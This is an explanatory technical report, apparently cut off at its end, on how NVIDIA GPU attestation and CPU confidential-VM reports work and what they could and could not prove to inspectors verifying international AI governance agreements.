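# GPU attestation in the first confidential-computing clouds, and what it shows for AI governance

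## Confidential computing, remote attestation and what AI governance wants from them

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the computing for modern AI. In GPU attestation, a GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings, so that someone elsewhere can check the chip before relying on it. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of techniques for running work on a machine whose operator cannot read or alter that work. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, describes its H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The company released the feature for early access in 2023, and cloud providers have since rented such GPUs to customers. Researchers in AI governance, who study how governments might set and enforce rules on AI, follow the technology because a regulator or treaty partner might one day want similar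 proof from chips in somebody else's data centre.

### The customer's problem

A company that rents a GPU in the cloud usually works inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The provider runs the hypervisor, the program that creates the VM and manages its memory. Encryption already protects the company's files on disk and on the network, but an ordinary server must hold data unencrypted in memory to compute on them. The provider can then read the VM's memory without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the host can read it too. Using a GPU also exposes the data in transit, because they normally travel unencrypted from the CPU to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server.

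The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) treats data in use, meaning data being processed, as the third state that needs protection, after data in transit and data at rest. It defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that is built into the hardware and can attest to its own state. A TEE is an isolated part of a chip or machine. According to ANSSI, a TEE on a CPU keeps the contents of its memory encrypted under a key specific to the workload, and no software outside the TEE can obtain that key, however privileged. The processor decrypts data as it reads them, computes, and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory.

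Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process, and developers had to split their programs into trusted and untrusted parts. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole VM, called a confidential VM, which can run existing software unchanged. Confidential computing protects secrecy and correctness but not availability, so the operator can still switch the machine off.

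The GPU cannot read a confidential VM's memory directly, because the isolation that blocks the hypervisor also blocks the GPU. NVIDIA's driver therefore runs inside the VM and passes encrypted data to the H100 through a shared buffer. The H100 also has its own TEE, with hardware firewalls that take effect when it starts in confidential mode, so a customer must check both the CPU and the GPU.

### Remote attestation, step by step

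Isolation alone does little for a remote customer, because the untrusted host starts the VM. The host could load altered software or pass off an ordinary VM as a confidential one. It can also read the VM's initial image unencrypted, as ANSSI points out, so any secret in that image is exposed before the TEE's protection begins. The customer has to send the secret later, once there is evidence of what is running.

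Four cryptographic tools supply that evidence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration is called a measurement. Only the holder of a private key can compute a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Certificates form a chain in which the chip maker's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the key of the individual chip, so a customer who knows only the root key can check millions of chips. A nonce is a new random number that the checking party picks for each check.

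Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give names to the parties. The attester is the device that produces the signed report. The verifier is the program or service that checks the report against expected values, and the relying party is whoever acts on the result. Protecting a machine learning model is one of their example uses, and in simplified form it runs as follows:

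1. A customer uploads a trained model in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own. The provider starts a confidential VM, and software inside it requests the key.
2. The customer's server sends back a nonce.
3. The hardware collects its measurements, adds the nonce and a public key that the VM has just generated, and signs the whole with its private key. This is the attestation report.
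4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain up to the chip maker's root, confirms that the nonce matches, and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. It then issues a signed statement of the outcome, the attestation token.
5. The customer's server, here the relying party, applies its own rules to the token. If the token passes, the server encrypts the model's key so that only this VM can open it, and sends it. If not, the server sends nothing and the provider holds a file it cannot read.

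The signature on an attestation report prevents the host from forging one, and the nonce prevents it from replaying an old one. The public key in the report matters because, according to ANSSI, proof of a genuine TEE shows only that such a TEE exists somewhere, not that the customer is talking to it or that it runs the right code. Tying the report to a key that only this VM holds is an example of binding, which means proving cryptographically that two things belong to the same machine.

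The nonce shows that the device signed the report after the nonce arrived. It doesn't show when the device took the measurements, which, as Birkholz and colleagues note, may have been long before, for example when it booted. The machine's state can also change the moment after signing.

A token can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a token from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. Either way, the relying party must trust the verifier, and the verifier must trust the manufacturer, which usually supplies the certificates and the known good values.

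### Whom a cloud customer trusts

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For an ordinary VM, it includes the provider's hypervisor and operating system. Confidential computing removes those from the base, leaving the chips, their firmware and the software inside the VM. However, ANSSI warns that cloud providers often supply part of that software, such as the firmware that boots the VM.

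The tenant trusts the chip makers but not the host. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, names the malicious infrastructure operator as the technology's primary adversary. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, states the usual assumptions for an Intel TDX server with an H100: the attacker controls the host and can access any memory or device outside the protected boundary, but the CPU, the TDX module and the GPU hardware work as their makers describe. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the provider's software as possibly hostile but trusts its physical infrastructure.

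Whether confidential computing covers physical attacks is less settled. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another tenant, a malicious administrator, a person with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. It reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude the last two. NVIDIA's account of the H100 lists physical attacks among the threats the chip addresses, but the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted because NVIDIA considers it secure against "everyday physical attack tools". The two positions are compatible if NVIDIA means only attackers with limited means.

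For most commercial purposes, planning for a modest attacker may be enough, since a provider caught opening up its own servers to steal from a customer would risk its whole business. ANSSI is more cautious, even about software attacks. It recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, but advises customers who think their provider may be actively hostile to use another provider or their own machines.

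### When the chips' owner is the one under inspection

Rules on advanced AI often depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, places obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that such rules rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. The difficulty is greater between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on its verifiability, meaning how well states can tell whether the others are complying. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the appeal of a TEE here is that verifiable information comes from the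 chip itself instead of from the hardware operator.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the party under inspection the Prover, which may be a company or a government, and the party that checks it the Verifier. Because their Verifier is an institution and not a checking program, "inspector" is less confusing. The Prover owns the chips, runs the host software, controls the building and normally chooses the software inside the TEE.

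Isolation lets a cloud customer hide what its VM runs from the host, but it also hides this from an inspector who wants to know, unless the VM's owner agrees to run software that reports on the work. Baker and colleagues still see a use for isolation in inspections, because an inspector could run an agreed test on a secret model inside a TEE and take away only the result, without either side seeing the other's material.

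The inspector also lacks the customer's leverage. A customer holds a key that the machine needs, and loses little by withholding it if the machine fails the check. An owner who doesn't want to be inspected can decline to produce a report. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation from such a refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but this works only if the inspector knows the chips exist.

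The strength of the attacker also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers did not design today's TEEs to resist an untrusted owner with unsupervised physical access. Using TEEs to enforce rules on AI would make them a more attractive target and make a successful attack more harmful. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, which differ greatly in what they could spend on such an attack.

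### Seven things an inspector might need

- Identity: proof of which individual chip signed a report, beyond the fact that some genuine chip did.
- Configuration: proof of the firmware that the chip runs and the security settings in force on it.
- Workload: proof of what the chip computed, whether as a count of operations or down to the model, data and code.
- Location: proof of where the chip physically is.
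- Completeness: proof that the reports leave out no relevant chips and no large use of the known ones.
- Independence from the vendor: the ability to rely on the evidence without having to trust the company that made the chip.
- Resistance to the owner: assurance that a party with the hardware in its hands cannot falsify the evidence, or at least cannot do so unnoticed.

Attestation was made to show a device's identity and its configuration, which are separate facts. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants to admit to its network only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. An inspector with a register of chips would likewise need to know which chip is attesting, as well as whether it is healthy.

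Workload verification can be more or less ambitious. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between counting the computation done, classifying it (AI or not, training or deployment), and verifying details such as whether a dataset contained weapons-related material. Baker and colleagues note that a truthful declaration can still describe a violation. Checking that a developer trained a model as claimed is therefore separate from checking that the model is allowed.

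Location matters most for export controls, which restrict where advanced chips may go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates the question of where a chip is from whether its users are legitimate and whether they use its computing power for prohibited purposes. A chip in an approved data centre can still serve a forbidden customer over the internet.

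*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that under an agreement limiting computing power, inspectors would have to verify all the compute above the threshold. Baker and colleagues split completeness into two tasks, ruling out undeclared work on declared clusters and ruling out undeclared clusters. They add two workload tasks, checking that declarations are truthful and that they are compliant, and reason that a cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks the inspector performs worst. The whole scheme's chance of detecting a cheat is therefore roughly the lowest of the four tasks' chances. This estimate ignores a cheat who spreads small violations across several tasks, but it explains why near-perfect reports from known chips would add little if hidden clusters were easy to build.

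Cloud customers have already accepted the chip maker, so independence from the vendor is hardly an issue for them. NVIDIA makes the H100, certifies its identity and hosts the service it offers as the main way to check the chip's reports. Two rival states might not both accept one company in all three roles. Baker and colleagues raise the case of verification between the United States and China, where an inspector may distrust a chip's designer or manufacturer and have to consider hidden flaws in the hardware.

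Most of the other needs depend on hardware that can resist its owner. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many uses, a device's owner must not be able to extract or modify its signing keys. A stolen key can be used to make other chips pass for the original, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security problem for remote checks of location. How much resistance is needed depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could break it, tamper-resistant if the cost would stop some attackers but not all, and tamper-evident if an attack may succeed but an inspection would quickly and cheaply reveal it. Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. That standard is easier to meet, but it requires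 letting inspectors into the building where the hardware is kept.

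## How an NVIDIA GPU produces its attestation report and how the report is checked

Every H100 proves its identity with its own private key. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's white paper for the early-access release, this identity key is half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair unique to the chip. NVIDIA burns it into fuses, which are tiny elements on the chip that the factory sets permanently, and destroys all other copies during manufacture. The company keeps the public key and signs a certificate for it, which a verifier can read from the GPU or fetch from an NVIDIA service.

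Anyone with a second copy of the private key could sign reports that appear to come from the chip. Customers have to take NVIDIA's word that no copy survives, and an inspector from a rival state would have to do the same.

### Starting in confidential mode

The cloud provider, whom the tenant doesn't trust, decides whether the GPU starts in confidential mode. A small memory chip on the GPU board stores this setting, and the provider can change the setting from the host or through the server's management controller. The change takes effect only after the GPU resets. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has wiped the previous tenant's data. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, its firewalls close off the protected part of its memory and most of its registers, the small storage locations that hold a chip's settings and status.

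A developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which an observer might use to infer what the GPU is doing. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so a tenant does not have to rely on the provider's account of how it configured the GPU.

NVIDIA signs all the firmware that runs on the GPU, and each stage of the boot checks the signature on the next stage before starting it. This is secure boot. The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence for Hopper, the H100's generation, and for its successor, Blackwell:

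1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from read-only code in the silicon as soon as the power comes on.
2. NVIDIA's driver sends the FSP the memory address of the next piece of firmware, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware.
4. The new firmware checks and loads the main program of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources.

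The driver includes these firmware files and runs inside the tenant's VM. The GPU therefore gets much of its firmware from outside and relies on the signatures to block anything NVIDIA did not write.

Secure boot alone would still accept an old NVIDIA release with a known flaw, because the old signature remains mathematically valid. The GPU therefore also hashes its firmware and stores the results, which is called measured boot. Nertney gives this as a reason why a user must check the attestation report even though the GPU refuses unsigned firmware. The report shows whether the firmware versions are the ones the user expects.

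### From the fused key to the attestation key

The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, not with its identity key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together this intermediate step from NVIDIA's driver code, patents and public talks. The GPU combines its fused secret with the measurements of specific firmware and derives a second key pair from the result. The private half is the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the public half, so a verifier can trace a report back to one particular chip.

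The chip derives its attestation key at each full reset. The derivation is deterministic, so a given chip produces the same key until its measured firmware changes. The key's certificate contains a firmware identifier, which the verifier compares with the report.

This arrangement limits the harm from a firmware flaw. If an attacker exploits the flaw to steal an attestation key, that key is tied to the flawed version, which a relying party can refuse. The arrangement offers no protection if someone extracts the fused secret itself, because they could then derive an attestation key for any firmware version.

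### The encrypted session with the driver

When the driver loads inside the confidential VM, it opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating a computer's components. The driver and the GSP then perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each sends the other a value over the open connection, and both compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the two values. They then derive a separate key for each channel between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the eight engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

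A Diffie-Hellman exchange does not by itself prove who is at the other end, so a hostile host could try to pose as the GPU. The certificates and the signed report let the VM verify that the other end is the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the VM fetches the report over the session it has just opened, so that a different device cannot answer in the GPU's place.

The GPU also will not open a second session until a reset has wiped its memory. Normally the driver shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this would destroy the session keys and force a reset, so tenants have to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded.

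### What the report contains

NVIDIA's attestation report is a standard SPDM 1.1 measurement response. It contains the verifier's nonce, the measurements, a data block identifying the driver and VBIOS versions, and the signature. Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in the report, each with a code for the measurement type, a size and a hash.

The GPU has dedicated hardware storage for up to 64 independent measurements. Each slot belongs to one measuring component and covers one state or several related ones. To stop later code from covering its tracks, the hardware extends a slot instead of overwriting it. In schemes of this kind, the new value is a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

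new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The final value then depends on everything added to the slot and the order in which it was added. Malicious firmware that loads late in the boot can add to the slot but cannot restore the value a clean boot would have left.

According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware during start-up, some states that change while the GPU runs, and the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU's internal processors. They also cover signed proprietary data, which NVIDIA does not describe further.

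An NVIDIA GPU measures selected high-value registers, enough to show that it completed its configuration for confidential mode as expected. Measuring every register and all of its memory would be ideal, but the designers rejected this as impractical, partly because of the volume. An H100 has 80 GB of main memory, and its principal register window alone spans 16 MB. A hash is also useful only if the verifier knows the correct value in advance. Much of a GPU's state depends on the work it is doing, so nobody could publish correct values for it.

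The GPU also records security events, errors and user-set policies. A manifest cannot give a single correct value for these, so the software in the VM has to determine whether they are acceptable.

The measurements are selective, so every record could match even if something outside them was wrong. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely that is because, as Gu and colleagues point out, NVIDIA keeps the specifications of its control registers private. A verifier can confirm that a record matches NVIDIA's published value without knowing exactly what the record covers. The measurements also leave out the tenant's program, model and data, so a GPU report alone is evidence of how the GPU is configured, but not of what it is running.

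### Which processor signs the report

Public sources agree that a processor on the GPU signs the report, but they disagree about which one. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, it is the GSP, where one partition handles SPDM messages and another signs them. Gu and colleagues identify the person who replied as an NVIDIA engineer. They also cite NVIDIA patents in which SEC2 handles attestation, and a 2023 conference talk in which the FSP does. They favour SEC2, which they describe as the only component with access to the fused identity key.

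Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function as its designs evolved. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is a fair conclusion for a tenant who trusts the whole chip. But estimating how hard it would be to steal the identity key requires knowing which processor can read it and what firmware runs there, and public sources do not establish either.

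### Checking the certificates

A verifier begins with a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by one for the GPU model, one for the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual chips), the device identity certificate and the attestation certificate. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver supplies the rest.

The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root, so it can reject any chain that does not lead back to NVIDIA. If it relied on the driver's copy, a compromised driver could present a false root with a complete set of false certificates beneath it, and every signature in the chain would be valid.

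A certificate chain might be valid even though the chip's key has leaked, so the verifier also contacts NVIDIA's revocation service. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists three possible answers: good, revoked or unknown. The service signs each answer, and the sample answer in the documentation is valid for 24 hours. If a verifier accepted a stored answer with that validity period, it could keep accepting a chip for up to a day after NVIDIA had revoked its certificate.

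Revocation is especially important for GPUs because their certificates effectively never expire. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the device's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no expiry. If a chip's key leaks, NVIDIA can use its revocation list to withdraw trust from the chip.

Once the chain has passed, the verifier uses the public key in the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report. It also confirms that the report contains the right nonce and that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

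### Comparing the measurements

The expected values are in reference manifests (RIMs), which NVIDIA generates when it builds each driver and VBIOS release. NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS versions independently, so each has its own manifest, and a verifier needs both. The verifier reads the two version identifiers from the report and uses them to fetch the matching manifests from NVIDIA's RIM service.

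According to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, in April 2025 anyone could list this service's manifests with a simple web request and download them by name. Driver manifests were named by chip and driver version, and VBIOS manifests by a longer identifier ending in the VBIOS version. The service also held manifests for NVIDIA's network cards and switches.

A forged manifest would make altered firmware look correct, so the verifier must authenticate the manifests too. Each manifest comes with its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a locally stored root. The verifier checks those certificates for revocation and then checks the manifest's signature. It also checks that the driver and VBIOS manifests do not both define an active value for the same record.

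The verifier then compares the records in the report with the allowed values in the manifests. If any record does not match, the verifier treats the GPU as being in an unexpected state. If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, which allows programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, to run on it. By default, NVIDIA's local verifier permits the switch only after a successful check.

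The user's own software makes the switch, so it protects a tenant who wants to avoid sending work to an unchecked GPU but would not stop an owner who wanted to skip the check. A regulator therefore could not rely on it to enforce the check.

### The local verifier and NRAS

A tenant can run these checks inside its own VM or send the report to NVIDIA. The local verifier is an open-source Python program that runs as a separate process in the confidential VM. It collects the report, performs the comparison and acts on the result. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the verifier still uses the company's RIM and OCSP services. Without an internet connection, it cannot fetch new manifests or check whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

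The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) moves the comparison to NVIDIA's cloud as well. In the exchange Nertney describes, software on the customer's side generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits, obtains the signed report from the GPU and sends the report, certificates and nonce to NRAS. The service carries out the checks, then issues an attestation token under a signing certificate that lasts 24 hours. The relying party verifies the token's signature with NVIDIA's public key and applies its own rules to the contents. NRAS also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same device, although in the 2023 design each server instance kept its own list, so it could detect only repeats of nonces it had handled itself.

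NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the hosted route as the most secure. A sound argument for this is that the VM has to trust a local verifier implicitly, and an intruder who had taken over the VM could make the verifier report success. NRAS runs outside the VM, and NVIDIA says it deploys the service in its own attested enclave. But this ranking depends on the relying party trusting NVIDIA. For an inspector who wants to depend on the vendor as little as possible, the local verifier has the advantage that anyone can read its code.

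NRAS also leaves NVIDIA some discretion over what counts as a pass. According to Nertney, the service applies a policy after the comparison, and this policy can accept a report in which some measurements do not match if NVIDIA already knows the reason. NVIDIA can also change the rules, as it did for pre-release drivers. It puts the certificates for these drivers' manifests "on hold", a form of revocation, and until December 2024 NRAS passed GPUs that used the drivers. Since then, according to NVIDIA, such a GPU fails unless the client explicitly asks to allow it. NVIDIA made this change on its own servers, so the same report could pass one day and fail the next.

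NVIDIA learns something about the GPU whichever verifier a customer uses. According to its privacy notices for NRAS and the RIM service, it collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies the GPU. NVIDIA also announced that from 15 August 2025 it would limit the rate of requests without an API key, and it requires a commercial licence from anyone who builds the software or services into a paid product.

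For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA offers an on-premises system called Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that the system stores copies of the manifests and revocation data locally, and that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Nertney warns that an isolated site may use stale revocation data, in which case it could accept a chip that NVIDIA had already revoked.

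Other companies' verifiers also depend on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service can check GPU reports with a local NVIDIA verifier instead of calling NRAS, but it still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### Reading one GPU's claims

An NRAS token consists of claims, each recording one fact about the GPU or the result of one check. Intel (2026) publishes a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs. The table gives the main claims for the first GPU, interpreted using NVIDIA's list of definitions, *GPU Claims*.

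| Claim | Value in the sample | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | true | The GPU produced the report after receiving this nonce. |
| Report signature | verified | The holder of the attestation key signed the report, and nobody has altered it since. |
| Report certificate chain | valid, status "good" | The key belongs to a device that NVIDIA certified and has not revoked. |
| Firmware identifier match | true | The signing key's certificate and the report refer to the same firmware. |
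| Measurement result | success | The measurements equal the values in NVIDIA's manifests. |
| Debug status | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities, which could expose data, are off. |
| Secure boot | true | The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Which driver release the report describes. |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which board firmware the report describes. |
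| Hardware model | GB100 | Which chip design the GPU uses. |
| Device identifier | a 48-digit number | Which individual GPU produced the report. |

The nonce match is useful only to a party that knows where the nonce came from. NRAS compares the nonce in the report with the one in the request, but someone who receives the token later has to compare the nonce in the token with the one they issued. In Intel's sample, both GPUs have the same nonce, which shows that they responded to the same request but not that they are in the same server.

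A successful measurement result shows only that the GPU matches the manifests for the versions it is running. An old driver with a known flaw also matches its own manifest, so an outdated GPU passes unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest's certificate. The relying party therefore has to decide which versions it will accept, and Intel's example policies do this by requiring exact version numbers. The certificates for the two manifests in the sample expire in October and December 2027. After that, an unchanged GPU would no longer pass every check unless NVIDIA reissued the manifests under new certificates.

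The device identifier is the claim closest to what an inspector checking chips against a register would need. It distinguishes the GPU from all others of the same model, and the signature and certificates support it. The claims do not include the GPU's location or operator, the program it is running, or how much computing it has done.

Intel also gives an example of a failure on a server with two GPUs. The first GPU passes every check. The second has a valid signature, a matching nonce, a certificate in good standing and secure boot switched on, but its measurement result is "comparison-fail", and neither its driver manifest nor its VBIOS manifest has the right version. The second GPU is genuine and its report is fresh, but the verifier cannot confirm its configuration. The overall result for the server is therefore false, and the relying party can use the individual claims to decide whether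 to take only the second GPU out of service.

Earlier tokens were less useful for such a diagnosis because version 2.0 of the claims used a single true-or-false value for five checks on the report's certificates, including expiry, revocation and the firmware identifier. Version 3.0, which NRAS introduced in April 2025, reports each check separately.

The overall token also contains a SHA-256 hash of each GPU's set of claims. Because NRAS signs the token, if someone replaced a failing GPU's claims with those of a healthy one, the claims would no longer match the hash.

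### What changed with Blackwell

NRAS began supporting Blackwell in January 2025. Blackwell's attestation reports still contain measurements that the verifier compares with driver and VBIOS manifests. The main changes are in how the GPU connects to the CPU and to other GPUs.

On Hopper, the standard confidential mode assigns one GPU to one VM. A tenant who wants several must take all eight GPUs in a server, together with the four switches that connect them, in a mode called Protected PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. The 2023 white paper had described encrypted transfers over NVLink. NVIDIA says that Protected PCIe omits this encryption to improve performance, and that attestation in this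 mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets a tenant attach up to eight GPUs to one confidential VM. With a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU can also connect more directly, without the shared buffer, by using two newer standards: TDISP, which admits a device to the VM's trusted environment, and IDE, which encrypts the PCIe link. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also support the scheme. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described the scheme in one passage as a future alternative.

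The boot process may also have changed with Blackwell. The Linux kernel's documentation describes the same FSP-led sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, in which SEC2 has no role. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that allows SEC2 to start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Both may be accurate if Blackwell products differ in how they boot.

NVIDIA's definitions of the claims are partly out of date. One claim records whether the verifier recognises the GPU's architecture, and its definition lists only Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere. In Intel's sample, however, a Blackwell GPU passes that check, so the service evidently accepts more architectures than its documentation lists.

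## How the GPU's report is combined with the CPU's

A GPU can pass all of NVIDIA's checks while the software that controls it leaks the customer's data. That software, NVIDIA's driver, runs on the CPU inside the confidential VM and holds the keys to the encrypted session with the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that the GPU's confidential mode cannot work without a CPU technology such as TDX or SEV to isolate the VM. Intel likewise describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE. A customer therefore needs evidence about both chips, and proof that it all comes from the same machine.

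### What the GPU's report leaves to the CPU

NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the part of the GPU's driver that runs in the core of the operating system. NVIDIA publishes a reference manifest for each driver release, but the manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. In the same thread, a user describes loading a modified kernel driver and finding that the GPU's measurements still matched the manifest.

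An attacker who replaced the driver could make it copy the session keys into memory that the host can read. The host could then decrypt everything that passes through the shared buffer, and the GPU's report would still look normal.

Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side. The VM can use the same two methods as the GPU's firmware, measured boot and secure boot. In measured boot, the CPU makes the first measurement, a hash of the VM's initial contents. In the usual secure boot order, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, the firmware checks the boot loader, the system then validates the kernel, and the kernel checks the signatures on hardware drivers. As on the GPU, only a measurement can distinguish the current release from an old one with a known flaw.

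In one common SEV-SNP arrangement, the CPU's measurement covers the VM's firmware, its kernel, the small file system it starts from and the kernel's start-up options, but not the disk that holds the customer's programs. Two Linux features can extend measurement to the disk. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files before the system uses them. The other, dm-verity, hashes every block of a disk and then hashes the hashes until a single root hash remains. If the VM's creator puts that root hash in the kernel's start-up options, the CPU's measurement of the options also covers the contents of the disk, including the driver.

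The same methods can identify the workload, which the GPU's report does not describe. An inspector trying to learn what a chip was computing would therefore have to start with the CPU's report and a list of approved VM images. The start-up measurements would not cover a model or dataset that arrived later, so software in the approved image would have to hash those files and record the result.

The CPU cannot measure whether the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device, which firmware it runs, or whether confidential mode is on, so the GPU's report supplies this information.

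### What the CPU's report contains

Intel calls the signed report on a TDX virtual machine a quote. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, list the fields that a verifier reads from it:

- a hash of the VM's initial contents;
- four runtime registers, which software can extend with further hashes but cannot overwrite;
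- a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM;
- security version numbers, which show whether the platform has the latest fixes;
- the VM's attributes, including whether it runs in a debug mode that lets the host read its memory;
- 64 bytes of custom data that the VM itself supplies.

On Google Cloud, the hash of the initial contents covers the VM's firmware, and the runtime registers cover the rest of the boot chain, according to *Confidential VM attestation*. Customers can add measurements of their own programs to the last runtime register.

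An SEV-SNP report comes from the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor built into AMD's CPUs. It contains a hash of the VM's initial contents, the VM's security policy, the platform's firmware versions and 64 bytes of custom data. SEV-SNP has no equivalent of TDX's runtime registers, so a customer must either include everything important in the initial contents that are hashed or use another component to record what loads later.

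The custom data field makes it possible to connect the CPU's report to something else. Sixty-four bytes are exactly enough for a SHA-512 hash, so software in the VM could compute

custom data = hash(nonce ‖ VM's public key ‖ GPU's report)

and ask the CPU to sign a report containing the result. A verifier that received the three inputs could recompute the hash and confirm that this VM had presented this GPU report in answer to this nonce. The CPU signs whatever the VM supplies, however, so the hash is only as trustworthy as the software that computed it.

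### Separate checks, a policy inside the VM, or one verifier

A customer can check the two reports separately. When Intel announced its joint work with NVIDIA, it described the need to gather evidence from two attestation services as the problem to be solved. Alibaba Cloud still documents the TDX check and the GPU check as two procedures for its confidential GPU machines. CENSUS, a security company, used both Intel's and NVIDIA's services when it tested Google's machines. Separate checks let customers choose their own verifiers, but customers then have to write the rule that connects the results. A rule that requires only that both reports pass would accept reports from two different servers.

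Another approach is to build the GPU check into the VM. Red Hat (2026) lists attestation before use as a condition for bringing a GPU inside the CPU's trust boundary, and software in the VM can enforce that condition. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* gives an example for containers, which are packaged programs that usually share one operating system. Kata, an open-source tool, starts a small VM for the containers, and a script in that VM runs NVIDIA's local verifier before the containers start.

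If the CPU's measurement covers that script and the verifier, a remote party can infer that the GPU passed from the CPU's report alone, without seeing the GPU's. The measured VM image won't use a GPU that fails the check, so if its containers are running, the GPU passed. The drawback is that the GPU policy becomes part of the image. If the image fixes which driver versions are acceptable, changing them produces a new hash, which every relying party has to approve.

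The third approach is composite attestation, in which a single service accepts both reports and issues one result. This suits a key broker, a server that holds a model's decryption key and releases it only to an approved machine. NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential inference (running a finished model) requires approved states for the CPU, the GPU, the guest (the software inside the VM) and the policy before a production key is released.

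In Intel's composite service, NRAS receives only the GPU's evidence, although NVIDIA has also described NRAS as verifying the GPU's report combined with CPU measurements.

### Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority is a verification service that Intel hosts. Its composite flow works as follows:

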